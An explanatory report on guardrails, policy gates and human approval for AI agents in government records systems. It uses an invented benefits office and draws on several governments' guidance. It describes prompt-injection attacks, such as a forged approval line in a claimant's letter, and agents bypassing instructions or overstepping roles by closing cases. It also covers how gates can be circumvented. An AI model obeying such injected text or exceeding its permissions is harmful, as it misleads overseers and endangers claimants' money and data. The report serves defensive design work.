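# Automated policy checks and guardrails for AI agents in government systems

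## What an AI agent does with government data and where a check can stop it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model (a program that generates text by predicting what comes next) chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling other software. Government bodies have begun to let agents read official records, and some plan to let them change the records too. They place guardrails around these agents. A guardrail is any automated control that can allow, alter, block or refer onward what an agent reads, writes or does while it runs. A guardrail is also a policy check if it applies a stated rule of the organisation or the law, such as a rule that keeps a caseworker's agent out of other people's files. Some guardrails are not policy checks, for example a filter that discards garbled text.

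*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes agentic systems as still in their infancy. Its example is Bürokratt, an Estonian government chatbot that the state is rebuilding so that a language model can query public databases to answer a citizen. The UK government proposed going further in *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, with an agent that could change the address on a person's digital driving licence, register them with a new doctor and register them to vote in the right constituency. A national rollout could follow from late 2027.

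### Chatbots, agents and tool calls

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which Rystrøm and colleagues use as a cautionary case, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The advice could do harm only if an employer acted on it. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for agencies in New South Wales, describes the difference this way: "Gen AI creates content. Agents act". An agent can do harm without a person first deciding to act on its output.

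Agents vary in how much they do alone. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with the task of arranging a meeting. At the lowest level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the next level, it drafts the invitation for approval. Above that, it books the meeting itself and reports what it did. At the highest level, it monitors people's calendars and reschedules within set limits.

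Ordinary government software also changes records, but its programmers fixed the order of the steps in advance. The UK government's explainer *AI Insights* contrasts this with an agent, which is given a set of capabilities, each described in plain language, and chooses among them as it works. A badly worded description can therefore lead the agent to choose the wrong one. Testers can inspect a fixed sequence before launch, but they cannot list every sequence an agent might put together. For this reason, Rystrøm and colleagues see a shift from evaluation after the fact to monitoring and intervention while the system runs.

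Those capabilities are called tools, and a tool call is a structured request from the agent to a program, such as "read record 123" or "change this address". Some calls only look something up. Government Digital Service's *Actions, skills and modes*, a set of design experiments for agentic chat, gives checking a car's MOT status as its example of a single action (the MOT is the UK's annual roadworthiness test). Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the cycle. The developer's application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with the arguments each one takes. The model replies with a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the operation and sends the result back with the conversation so far, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Because the model "never runs anything on its own", in Anthropic's words, other code can always step in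 between the request and the operation.

Whose code can stop a tool call depends on who runs the tool. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's servers execute the call and normally return the result to the model before the customer's application receives anything. A check in a government department's own code would then run too late to stop the call.

### Why government records raise the stakes

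A public body usually holds tax, health or benefits records because a law lets it collect them, and the law also limits who may look at them and why. An agent that opens the wrong file breaks those limits before it produces any output. The Government of Canada says that giving an agent broad access without proper configuration can lead to unauthorised access to personal information. It also sees risks to fairness and transparency where decisions affect people's rights, finances or access to services.

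The people in those records often cannot switch to another provider. Think Digital Partners' *Agentic AI wave* (2025), a trade-press account of a panel discussion, lists this lack of choice as one reason agents are different in government. A bank customer who distrusts the bank's software can change banks, but a benefits claimant has only one benefits office to use.

Rystrøm and colleagues point out that administrative law in most democracies also requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions to the people affected, so that those people can contest them. A language model can easily produce a fluent explanation, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the real basis of its output. Record-keeping duties also apply. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum background* lists records obligations, along with privacy and access control, among the layers that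 apply throughout an agentic workflow. In Canada, an agent's logs must satisfy the rules on information management and on preserving evidence for litigation.

Existing oversight is poorly suited to AI agents. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* and found that data-protection and security units typically step in at set events, such as a new project or a new kind of data, and rarely continue oversight after approval. An agent produces far more events than these units could review individually. Six officials, all recruited through a course that Schmitz coordinated, cannot represent public administration in general, but the mismatch they describe results as much from the speed of agents as from German practice.

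### An invented benefits office

Suppose, as an invented example, that a benefits office gives each of its officers an agent. The agent can open case files, send text to an outside translation company, change the bank account on a claim, waive the repayment of an overpaid benefit, and draft letters. The office has five rules:

1. Read only the files of cases assigned to that officer.
2. Change a bank account only after the claimant has confirmed and a second officer has approved.
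3. Medical details must not leave the system.
4. Waive a repayment where it would cause undue hardship.
5. Answer every claimant within 28 days.

The office would not enforce these rules by typing them into the agent's prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts work. An instruction in a prompt only makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Many developers put rules in prompts, and the terminology encourages it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents*, for example, lists "guidelines and guardrails" together under the agent's written instructions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may even bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives. According to Anthropic's manual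 for Claude Code, an agent for programmers, the surrounding program enforces the permission rules by allowing an action, asking a person or denying it, and nothing in the prompt changes what that program allows.

Enforcing a rule requires a mechanism outside the prompt, either a gate or a filter. A gate is a policy check in ordinary code that allows or refuses a proposed tool call before it runs and always gives the same answer for the same facts. For rule 1, a gate would look up the officer's caseload and refuse any file that is not on it. Programmers can write a gate directly into the application or use a separate policy engine. A filter is a guardrail that uses a classifier or a language model to assess text or an action. For rule 3, a filter might estimate whether an outgoing letter contains medical details.

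The gate and the filter can each be wrong, but in different ways. If the caseload list is out of date, the gate will refuse the same file every time until somebody corrects the list. A filter can err on any case, and may pass a sentence in one wording but stop it in another. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using a second agent to validate new tasks against policy. That agent is a filter, even if its instructions sound official.

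### One request, followed through the system

Suppose a claimant writes to a government office in Polish. She has changed banks and gives her new account number. She also says that she has had an operation and cannot work, and she asks the office to drop the £640 she owes from an earlier overpayment. Her officer tells an AI agent, "Deal with the letter on claim 2207." A check can act at six places in this job: the user's input, the retrieved documents, the proposed tool call, the tool's result, the final text and the log.

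At the user's input, a gate can compare the claim number with the officer's caseload and refuse before the model starts. It can do little about the rest of the sentence, since "deal with" could mean almost any action. More detailed requests can also cause problems. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a user asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, although the user should not be able to delete logs. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the documentation for a common agent toolkit, developers can run an input check before the main model or in parallel with it. Running them in parallel saves time, but the agent may already be at work when the check finishes.

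The agent now needs the letter and the case file, and code can limit what it fetches. *Working with agents*, a toolkit from Defra, the UK's environment department, bases access on the user's identity, so an agent cannot retrieve anything its user could not open. That would satisfy rule 1 only if the office's permissions follow its case assignments. If an officer's account could open every file in the region, the officer's agent could too.

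A harder problem is prompt injection, which is text in a document, message or web page that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Programmers largely stopped an older attack, SQL injection, by having the database engine keep commands and data apart, but a language model can't separate them because it processes everything in the prompt as one run of text from which to predict the next piece. The claimant's letter could therefore carry a faint line saying that the second officer has already approved the new account. A filter may catch that line, but there are endless ways to rephrase it. David C prefers safeguards outside the model that limit what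 it can do. He also passes on a principle from a discussion between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After reading the letter, the agent could then do no more than the claimant could, which is to request a change of account. To apply the principle, the system needs provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and what it has passed through.

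The most consequential checks belong at the proposed tool call. When the model proposes changing the account on claim 2207, a gate can check the office's own records for the claimant's confirmation and the second officer's approval, rather than relying on the model's output or the letter. If the approval is missing, the job doesn't have to end. OpenAI's toolkit can pause the run, save its state, wait for a person to approve or reject the call, and then resume from the same place. The gate has to repeat its check at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against systems that check permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" that is no longer valid. In the benefits office, a permission could also become invalid for an innocent reason, such as a case moving to another officer at noon.

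Rule 3 is also at stake here, because the letter is in Polish and the agent proposes to send it, including its mention of the claimant's operation, to the translation company. A check on the final reply would not detect this disclosure. The example assumes that the language model runs inside the office's boundary. Many models run in an outside provider's cloud, in which case the medical details leave that boundary as soon as the model reads the file, unless the office counts the provider as part of its system. A similar gap can occur between agents. In OpenAI's toolkit, when several agents work in a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect.

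When a check breaks, for example because the approvals database is down, it either lets the action proceed (fail-open) or stops it (fail-closed). OpenAI recommends failing closed for sensitive cyber security work. Failing closed would also protect the claimant's money in the benefits office, but it would cause delay, and the 28 days of rule 5 would keep running.

The next place for a check is the tool's result. The operation has already run by then, so the check cannot undo a change to an account, but it can still control what reaches the model. If the agent asked for an address and the database returned the whole file, code can remove the medical notes before the model reads them, which keeps them out of its letters. Results can also carry injected instructions, since a tool may send arbitrary text back to the model, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes. The translation company's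 reply therefore needs the same scrutiny as the letter.

Finally, the agent drafts a reply to the claimant. A filter can look for medical details and remove them or hold the letter for the officer. Read literally, rule 3 would stop the office from mentioning the claimant's operation even to the claimant, so someone has to decide whether the rule is meant to apply there. If the draft says the office has waived the £640, a gate can run code that looks for a completed waiver and holds the letter if there is none. This lookup can't determine whether the waiver was right under rule 4, because that depends on hardship.

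The last place for a check is the log, which records what the agent read, requested and did. A monitor that reads the log cannot prevent an action already recorded, but it can suspend the agent before the next one. The Government of Canada describes an illustrative agent that should only draft replies but starts triggering case closures during a surge of work. The remedy is an automatic pause, an alert and a tested way to reopen the cases. David C adds that attackers usually need several tries, so failed tool calls can be an early sign of an attack. These checks work only if the agent cannot alter the log, and both the Canadian guide and the Australian Signals Directorate call for such logs.

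The two sources differ on what the office should log. David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. The Canadian guide says to record the name of the tool, the time, the outcome and the type of data passed, and to include the actual values only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires them. The fuller log is better evidence, but it also stores the claimant's medical details in a second place.

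### Counting a check's errors

A check makes an error when it lets a violation through (a miss) or stops a legitimate action (a false block). Suppose the agents in the invented office propose 1,000 tool calls in a week, and 40 of those calls break a rule.

| | Check blocks | Check allows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Call breaks a rule | 30 | 10 (misses) | 40 |
| Call is legitimate | 20 (false blocks) | 940 | 960 |
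| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The check misses 10 of 40 violations (25 per cent) and wrongly blocks 20 of 960 legitimate calls (about 2 per cent). Of the 50 calls it blocks, 30 are violations, so its precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is 60 per cent. An officer who reviews the blocked calls will therefore find that two in five were legitimate, even though the check blocks only a small share of legitimate calls.

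Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. Write *v* for the share of calls that break a rule, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-block rate:

precision = *v*(1 − *m*) / [*v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*f*]

With *v* at 4 per cent, this gives the 60 per cent above. If only 4 calls in 1,000 break a rule and the check is unchanged, precision drops to about 13 per cent, or roughly one correct block in eight. In a laboratory test where half the cases are violations, the same check would have a precision of 97 per cent. A precision figure therefore means little unless the share of violations among the cases is also known.

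Errors also accumulate over a long job. If a case takes 20 legitimate calls and each has an independent 2.1 per cent chance of a false block, about a third of such cases will stall at least once. An attacker who can try ten different wordings against a filter that misses a quarter of attacks will get at least one through 94 per cent of the time, again if the tries are independent. Rewording doesn't help an attacker get past a gate unless it changes the facts that the gate looks up.

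## What governments ask automated checks to do

Several governments have published guidance on AI agents since late 2025, and they mostly ask for the same things: narrow permissions, a check on each request, human approval of serious actions and a way to stop the agent. They disagree about which actions need approval. Agencies don't have to follow most of this guidance.

### Which guidance is mandatory

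The most widely backed guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in four other countries, is also the most cautious. The agencies say that organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before handing it to an agent. The invented benefits office would not meet the first condition, since its agent reads medical details and changes bank accounts. The recommendations are not binding in themselves.

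Digital NSW says its guidance is not mandatory. The binding rules are in the laws it lists, including the state's privacy and records acts. At the federal level, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has added eight statements on agents to its technical standard for AI, on topics including governance, memory and monitoring. It describes them as best-practice guidance and uses "must" only when referring to existing legislation, policies and standards.

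The Government of Canada also offers its guide as practical direction. The guide tells departments to check whether a planned agent falls under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the federal rules for systems that make or help make administrative decisions. An agent that recommends whether to waive a debt could therefore be subject to obligations under the directive that the guide does not create.

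*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, announced guidance for organisations that deploy agents they have built or bought. Under the guidance, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and access, set checkpoints for human approval, apply technical controls such as lists of permitted services, and train the people who use the agent. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the current text, version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports in *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the revision added case studies of organisations applying the framework and advice on third-party agents and multi-agent systems.

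In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency co-wrote the five-country guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal agencies, has been working on how to identify agents. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, describes that work in a FedScoop opinion piece, *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. He writes that NIST noted in August that model-level guardrails are not enough on their own. In September, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence outlined an effort to demonstrate how software teams can identify, authenticate and authorise agents, though such a demonstration imposes no duty on agencies.

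Greatwood wants every agent to have its own identity, because a log entry under an employee's name may not show whether the employee or the agent acted. He has a commercial interest in such controls, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the same thing.

Guidance shows what governments intend, but it is not evidence that the controls work. The five countries' agencies acknowledge that many methods for evaluating agent security are still evolving, can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They write that this makes reliable validation "nearly impossible".

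### What code can enforce

Some of the requests translate directly into gates, because code can apply them by looking up a fact, such as whether a tool is on a list. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a central policy decision point, which is a single service that allows or refuses each request an agent makes. It also recommends deny lists of forbidden actions, and credentials for high-impact actions that are issued only when an agent needs them. It says agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and a person should review any request to delete a log before it goes ahead. The Government of Canada asks for read-only access by default, with permission to send or update added only for the step that needs it. Digital NSW tells an agent's owner to set out what the agent may do, what needs approval and what only a person may do, and then to lock those limits.

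The Digital Transformation Agency also asks for typed interfaces, in which each field of a tool call accepts only one kind of value. In the benefits office, this would stop an agent from putting a sentence in the account-number field, though a fraudster's account number would still pass if it were correctly formatted.

Other requirements contain words that code can't interpret. The Australian Signals Directorate says that no agent should carry out a "high impact" action without prior approval, but a gate needs a list of such actions to enforce this. The directorate wants designers or operators, never the agent, to decide in advance which actions need approval, based on each action's potential impact, its likelihood and how easily it can be reversed.

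The list can go out of date without anybody noticing. Suppose the benefits office classes a change of phone number as trivial, and a year later starts sending security codes by text. Changing the number is now the first step in taking over someone's claim, but the gate still lets it through.

Some judgements can only be made while the agent is running. The Australian Signals Directorate wants agents to stop and call a person in uncertain situations, and wants monitors to flag differences between an agent's stated plans and its actions. It usually takes a filter to decide whether a situation is uncertain or an action differs from the plan. The Government of Canada says to treat outside text as data to analyse, never as instructions. A gate can't confirm that a language model has followed this rule, but it can limit the damage if the model hasn't.

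The Digital Transformation Agency's call for auditable reasoning logs is similarly hard to enforce fully with automated checks. Code can block any action that lacks a written explanation, but it cannot verify that the explanation is true.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and escalate when in doubt, but also that they keep some functions working when others fail. An office can do both by setting the response to a failure separately for each tool. For example, if the benefits office's approvals database goes down, the gate could refuse every change of bank account while the agent continues to read files and draft letters.

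A third group of requirements binds only the organisation. Digital NSW asks for a named owner for every agent and suggests a default limit of three to five agents per owner. The Government of Canada wants departments to pause, reassign or deactivate an agent when its owner leaves, unless someone else explicitly takes it over. Code can help enforce this, for example by suspending any agent whose owner is no longer in the staff directory, but it can't ensure that the new owner is competent. The Canadian guide therefore calls for training in how to use agents and in the limits of existing legal authority.

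Testing the checks is one of these organisational duties. Before a pilot, Digital NSW asks agencies to validate that policy checks, anomaly detection and shutdown paths are effective. It sets no maximum miss rate or false-block rate, so each agency has to decide what "effective" means and could consider the requirement met after a handful of successful trials.

### From capabilities to controls

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has made the most detailed attempt to turn such aims into a list of controls. Its Responsible AI team publishes the *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC), and *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the full method. A team building an agent lists what the agent can do, works out what could go wrong, and then looks up controls for each risk.

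The starting point is the agent's capabilities, the actions it can take by itself, rather than the tools it uses. Khoo and colleagues argue that rules for individual tools would soon go out of date. Several search tools do much the same job, and a single connector to a code repository can both read and change code. They define 13 capabilities in three groups. Cognitive capabilities include planning and delegating to other agents, interaction capabilities include official communication and payments, and operational capabilities include running code and managing files and data. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* counts a whole system as having a capability if any agent in it does.

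The next step in ARC is to identify risks, each of which combines a part of the system, a way for it to fail and a resulting harm. Khoo and colleagues distinguish three ways to fail: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. For example, the risk that an agent overwhelms a database with repeated queries combines the data-management capability, a failure by the agent and a security harm. Some risks arise whatever the agent's capabilities are, because they come from its basic components, such as its memory or instructions, or from the design of the system. The draft register lists 46 risks, with controls numbered up to 88.

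The team then scores each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. The organisation sets a minimum for each score, and a risk needs controls only if it reaches both. In one example, 38 risks apply to a hypothetical research agent. With minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 risks remain, and they lead to 17 controls.

This saves work, but it can exclude severe but unlikely risks to government records. If the benefits office sets both minimums at 3, a leak of every claimant's medical history might score 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, and so drop off the list. The office could lower its likelihood minimum, but it would then have many more minor risks to deal with. It could also make an exception for any risk with an impact of 5.

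Controls come in three levels. Level 0 controls are fundamental requirements, Level 1 controls are those a team should adopt or meaningfully adapt, and Level 2 controls are best practice for high-risk systems. GovTech Singapore recommends a comply-or-explain approach, in which a team either applies a control or justifies leaving it out. Finally, the team considers the residual risk that remains with the controls in place and adds more controls if it is still too high.

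File and data management is the capability that matters most for government records. It covers reading, creating, changing and querying anything from a PDF to a database. The register lists four main risks for it. The controls and levels in the table below come from Khoo and colleagues, and the last column, added for this report, shows who or what has to make the decision.

| Risk | Control | Level | What makes the decision |
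|---|---|---:|---|
| Overwriting or deleting data | Keep earlier versions or recoverable copies | 0 | Code |
| | Give no write access unless strictly necessary | 1 | The organisation, then code |
| | Require human approval for destructive changes | 1 | A person, after code pauses the call |
| Overloading the database | Limit the rate of operations | 0 | Code |
| | Store the results of repeated queries | 0 | Code |
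| | Check queries for efficiency before they run | 2 | Code |
| Exposing sensitive data | Detect personal information in the data the agent reads | 1 | A filter |
| | Give no access to sensitive data unless strictly required | 2 | The organisation, then code |
| Prompt injection through files | Refuse unknown or outside files until something has scanned them | 0 | Code, relying on a scanner |

If the agent wrongly changed the bank account number in claim 2207, the benefits office could restore the old number from an earlier version of the record, but this would not recover a payment already sent to the new account. The office therefore still needs rule 2, which requires confirmation and a second approval before the change takes effect.

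Detecting personal information helps even less. Almost every file in a benefits office contains some, so a filter that stopped the agent whenever it found any would block nearly all legitimate work. The gate for rule 1, which checks the officer's caseload, is more useful here. Withholding sensitive data is a stronger control, though the agent will need medical details for some claims. The register lists withholding data as only a Level 2 control, but there is a good case for treating a benefits system as high-risk.

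The claimant's letter is an outside file, so the office should scan it. A scanner that looks only for malicious software would not detect an injected instruction, so the office would also need a prompt injection filter. In its example of a fact-checking agent, GovTech Singapore lists sophisticated prompt injection as a residual risk even after adding such filters. It plans to monitor the agent's calls and outputs for unusual activity.

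That example also shows how much permissions matter. The fact-checking agent can only read its databases, so GovTech Singapore gives the risk of overwriting or deleting data the lowest possible score, 1 for impact and 1 for likelihood. For an invented agent that builds and deploys web applications, Khoo and colleagues score the same risk at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Removing write access eliminates nearly all of this risk without requiring anyone to judge the agent's behaviour, but it also prevents the agent from doing tasks such as updating a claimant's address.

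Unlike general principles, ARC gives a team a concrete place to start. However, Khoo and colleagues state that the framework has not been empirically evaluated, and they leave validating its risks and controls to future work. The register is also visibly a draft, since the paper gives a count of 48 applicable risks for the web-application agent, two more than the register contains.

### The argument over human approval

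Nearly all of the guidance calls for human oversight of agents, but this can mean approving each action in advance or watching a system that is already running. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026), a law firm's account of the Singapore framework's first version, gives deleting data, sending communications and making payments as examples of actions that could need approval. The other sources set different thresholds for approval.

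| Source | When a person steps in |
|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate | Before any high-impact action, and wherever an error would be costly, such as deleting critical records |
| Government of Canada | Before any action that changes a system's state, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible |
| Singapore's framework, in Davis Wright Tremaine's account | At significant checkpoints, which could include high-stakes or irreversible actions |
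| Digital Transformation Agency | At defined decision points; people may otherwise observe a running system and intervene when needed |
| Digital NSW | Where the agent's owner has decided that approval is necessary; checkpoints are otherwise optional for autonomous agents |

The Canadian rule is the strictest for everyday work because it requires approval for every change by default. In the benefits office, correcting a misspelt street name would need approval unless the office could show that the change was harmless and easy to undo. Under the Digital NSW guidance, the agent's owner could allow the same correction.

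US officials disagreed about human oversight of AI agents at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, questioned whether agencies can keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would rather have the tools do the work and report back, with continuous monitoring and tightly limited privileges. He also said he would not give an agent his own access rights.

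Phogat and Rojas may disagree less than it seems. They differ on how much a person can realistically review, but Phogat did not say that a person must approve every tool call, and Rojas did not propose leaving agents unsupervised. The benefits office example shows why Rojas is worried. If the office's agents propose 1,000 tool calls a week, approving all of them at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours, most of one officer's working week. Approving only the 150 calls that change a record or send something outside would take five hours.

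Even with enough staff, a reviewer may approve a bad action without noticing. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has performed reliably in the past. The Government of Canada expects reviewers to tire and wants departments to plan for fatigue. It also warns that employees who stop practising a task become slower to notice when something is wrong.

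A good automated check can make this worse. In the earlier example, the check lets 950 calls through, of which 10 break a rule, so an officer who reviews them will see 94 legitimate calls for every violation. The check has removed most of the violations that might have kept the officer alert, and those it missed may also be hard for a person to recognise.

Monitoring after the event, which Rojas favours, works best when an office can reverse the action. If an agent puts a case in the wrong queue, a monitor can flag it an hour later with little harm done. If it pays a fraudster or sends a medical file to the wrong company, the harm has happened by the time a report arrives. Phogat's position is strongest for actions like these, and the Canadian exception for trivially reversible actions makes much the same distinction.

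To reduce the load on people, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests having several agents agree before a moderate-stakes action goes ahead. Only high-stakes actions would also need a person's approval. But the agents' judgments may not be independent. Digital NSW warns of conformity bias, in which one agent makes a mistake and others copy it or accept it without question. A forged line in the claimant's letter could also mislead every agent that reads it.

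Measuring how often reviewers catch wrong actions would settle part of this dispute, but neither official gave a figure in MeriTalk's account. To gather its own evidence, an office could have experts occasionally do an agent's tasks by hand and compare the results, as the Government of Canada suggests. It could also add proposals it knows to be wrong to the approval queue and count how many its officers reject. If they reject only half, the office has reason to rely less on their approval and more on gates or limits on what the agent can do.

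## How rule-based checks on agent actions are built

A gate needs a point in the software where every tool call has to stop, and facts that the agent cannot alter. The rules can be short. Two of the benefits office's five rules take about a dozen lines of code, and most of what can go wrong with them comes from the design around that code.

### From a proposed call to an answer

Each time the model outputs a tool call, the agent's software runs a piece of code called a hook, which pauses the call and sends it to a policy engine, a program that evaluates rules stored separately from the rest of the application. The engine looks up the facts that the rules mention and returns "allow", "refuse" or "refer to a person". The tool runs only if the result is "allow".

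*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a design of this kind in detail, the Open Agent Passport from the software company APort Technologies. The engine confirms that the agent's credential is active and lists the requested action, finds the policy for that action, and checks the call against the policy's rules one at a time. It refuses the call if any rule is broken. Otherwise, it allows the call or, if the credential requires approval, refers it to a person. The published software does not yet make referrals, so the benefits office would have to build that part itself.

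A refusal can also go back to the agent. The policy engine described in *Sapien* (2026) does this because sending every blocked call to the user would shift the burden of enforcement onto the user. Returning the refusal works when the agent can fix the problem, such as a mistyped claim number. The agent cannot supply the second officer's approval required by rule 2, so the gate has to refer a call that lacks it to a person.

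*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement. The model picks an action type from a fixed list, ordinary code decides whether to allow the action, and a trusted adapter then builds the request, so the model never writes a raw request to a sensitive tool. A persuasive letter may change what the model proposes, but not how the code decides whether to allow it.

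### Closing the other routes

A gate checks only the actions that pass through it. Suppose the benefits office puts a gate on `read_file` but also gives the agent a search tool that returns extracts from any case. The agent can then read extracts from a colleague's file without calling `read_file`. The remedy is to make every relevant action pass the check before it takes effect, which security engineers call complete mediation.

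*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system whose guarantee depends on two conditions, one of which is complete mediation. FORGE wraps the functions that several agent frameworks use to send tool calls. It also wraps two libraries for web requests, because a tool's own code may contact a server directly. Code that writes to the network at a lower level would still bypass these wrappers.

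The office can reduce this risk by keeping credentials away from the agent. FORGE can add a credential to a web request after the policy has allowed it, so the agent never needs to hold one. If the records database accepts only the gate's credential, it will reject requests that arrive by a route everyone forgot about. The same precaution covers a hook that stops running. Uchibeke's design assumes that the agent's software always calls the hook. If the software doesn't, the hook can't refuse the action, but the agent still has no credential for the database.

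FORGE's other condition is that the facts given to the rules match what happened. The gate for rule 2 therefore reads the approval from the office's own table instead of asking the model, and only the second officer's login should be able to write to that table. Palumbo and colleagues apply the same principle to an agent that writes software. Their policy stops the agent from publishing code until a security scanner has passed it, and the scan has to come after the edit it covers. The policy takes the result from the scanner's recorded output, so the agent cannot just claim a pass.

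### Rules 1 and 2 as code

The pseudocode below is for the invented office. Rule 1 limits reading to the officer's own cases, and rule 2 requires confirmation and a second approval for a new bank account.

```
on read_file(claim):
    allow if caseload.officer_for(claim) == session.officer
    otherwise refuse "not on this officer's caseload"

on change_bank_account(claim, new_account):
    refuse "claimant has not confirmed this account"
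        unless confirmations.exists(claim, new_account)
    refer to a second officer
        unless approvals.exists(claim, new_account,
                   by anyone except session.officer)
    otherwise allow

on any other call:
    refuse "no rule covers this call"
```

The model supplies only the claim number and the new account number. The officer's identity comes from the login session, and the caseload, confirmations and approvals are stored in tables that the agent cannot edit.

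Suppose officer O-14 asks the agent to deal with the letter on claim 2207. The agent proposes `read_file(2207)`, and the gate allows the call because the caseload table lists O-14 against that claim. The claimant has already confirmed a new account ending 4471, and officer O-22 has approved it. But a fraudster has tampered with the letter, adding a faint line that gives an account ending 9035 and states that the second officer has agreed. The agent proposes a change to 9035. The gate, which never reads the letter, searches the confirmations table for that claim and account, finds nothing, and refuses the change.

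The log would then hold two entries:

```
10:02:11  agent A-31 for officer O-14
          read_file, claim 2207
          policy version 12; caseload shows O-14
          ALLOW

10:02:58  agent A-31 for officer O-14
          change_bank_account, claim 2207, account ending 9035
          policy version 12; no confirmation for this account
          REFUSE: claimant has not confirmed this account
```

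Uchibeke's log entries contain the agent, the tool, its parameters, the decision, the time and a digital signature. The invented entries add the facts consulted and the policy version, so that an auditor can run the decision again. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that policy checks must give the same answer for the same inputs, because otherwise nobody could verify an audit log. For a benefits office, the inputs include the caseload at the time, so rerunning a decision from March against today's caseload would show very little about the original decision.

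Small omissions in the code can undo a rule. Both lookups for the bank account include the account number as well as the claim. If both had left out the account number, the approval for 4471 would also have let 9035 through. Palumbo and colleagues' rules for a simulated airline have a similar gap. They require a customer's confirmation before the agent changes a reservation, but accept any confirmation from earlier in the conversation, even one for a different reservation. Their rules for a simulated shop accept an earlier confirmation only if it was for the same order.

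The pseudocode also has a gap. Rule 1 covers only reading, so an officer's agent could change the bank account on a colleague's claim if the claimant had confirmed and another officer had approved. The office may have intended this or overlooked it, but the policy engine will enforce the rules as written either way. Some researchers have tried generating rules automatically from a policy document, which can leave out conditions in the same way.

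Programmers would write these rules in a policy language such as Cedar, or Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent policy engine. Cedar evaluates the attributes of a request, according to Palumbo and colleagues, so it suits rules about who may read which file. Rego also has some built-in functions for following links between items, such as one that finds everything reachable from a given item. Neither language lets programmers define the open-ended chains that some history-dependent rules need, but rules 1 and 2 require only a few lookups.

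### Whose permissions the agent uses

The easiest way to connect an agent to a records system is to let it log in as an officer, but this gives it every permission the officer has, including those irrelevant to the agent's task. Uchibeke's "passport" gives the agent its own identity through a signed credential that lists what it may do and within what limits. One example caps payments at $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. The engine verifies the signature at every call, and if somebody suspends the passport, the next call fails.

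An agent with its own identity can create a different problem. An agent that serves 40 officers needs access to all 40 caseloads, so if the gate checked only the agent's identity, any officer could reach any of those files by asking the agent. The gate therefore has to check that the agent has permission for that type of action and that the officer has permission for that case. In the pseudocode, this would take one extra line under each tool.

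The policy engine also has to check for itself who is making each request. In FORGE, the agent's software sends a certificate, a login token or a key, and the engine verifies it with the service that issued it. The engine rejects any request it cannot verify, so a compromised agent can't obtain another officer's access just by naming that officer.

Permissions can also expire quickly. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that research the side effects of medicines. One agent needed approval to query a US Food and Drug Administration database of drug labels, and the approval lapsed whenever another agent gave it a new job. Over 15 trials, FORGE blocked 40 queries that lacked a current approval. The agent obtained approval each time, and all 15 trials produced the right answer, though the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59. In the benefits office, permission to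 open claim 2207 could end with the job, so that the agent could not use it to follow an instruction hidden in the next claimant's letter.

### Labels and fields

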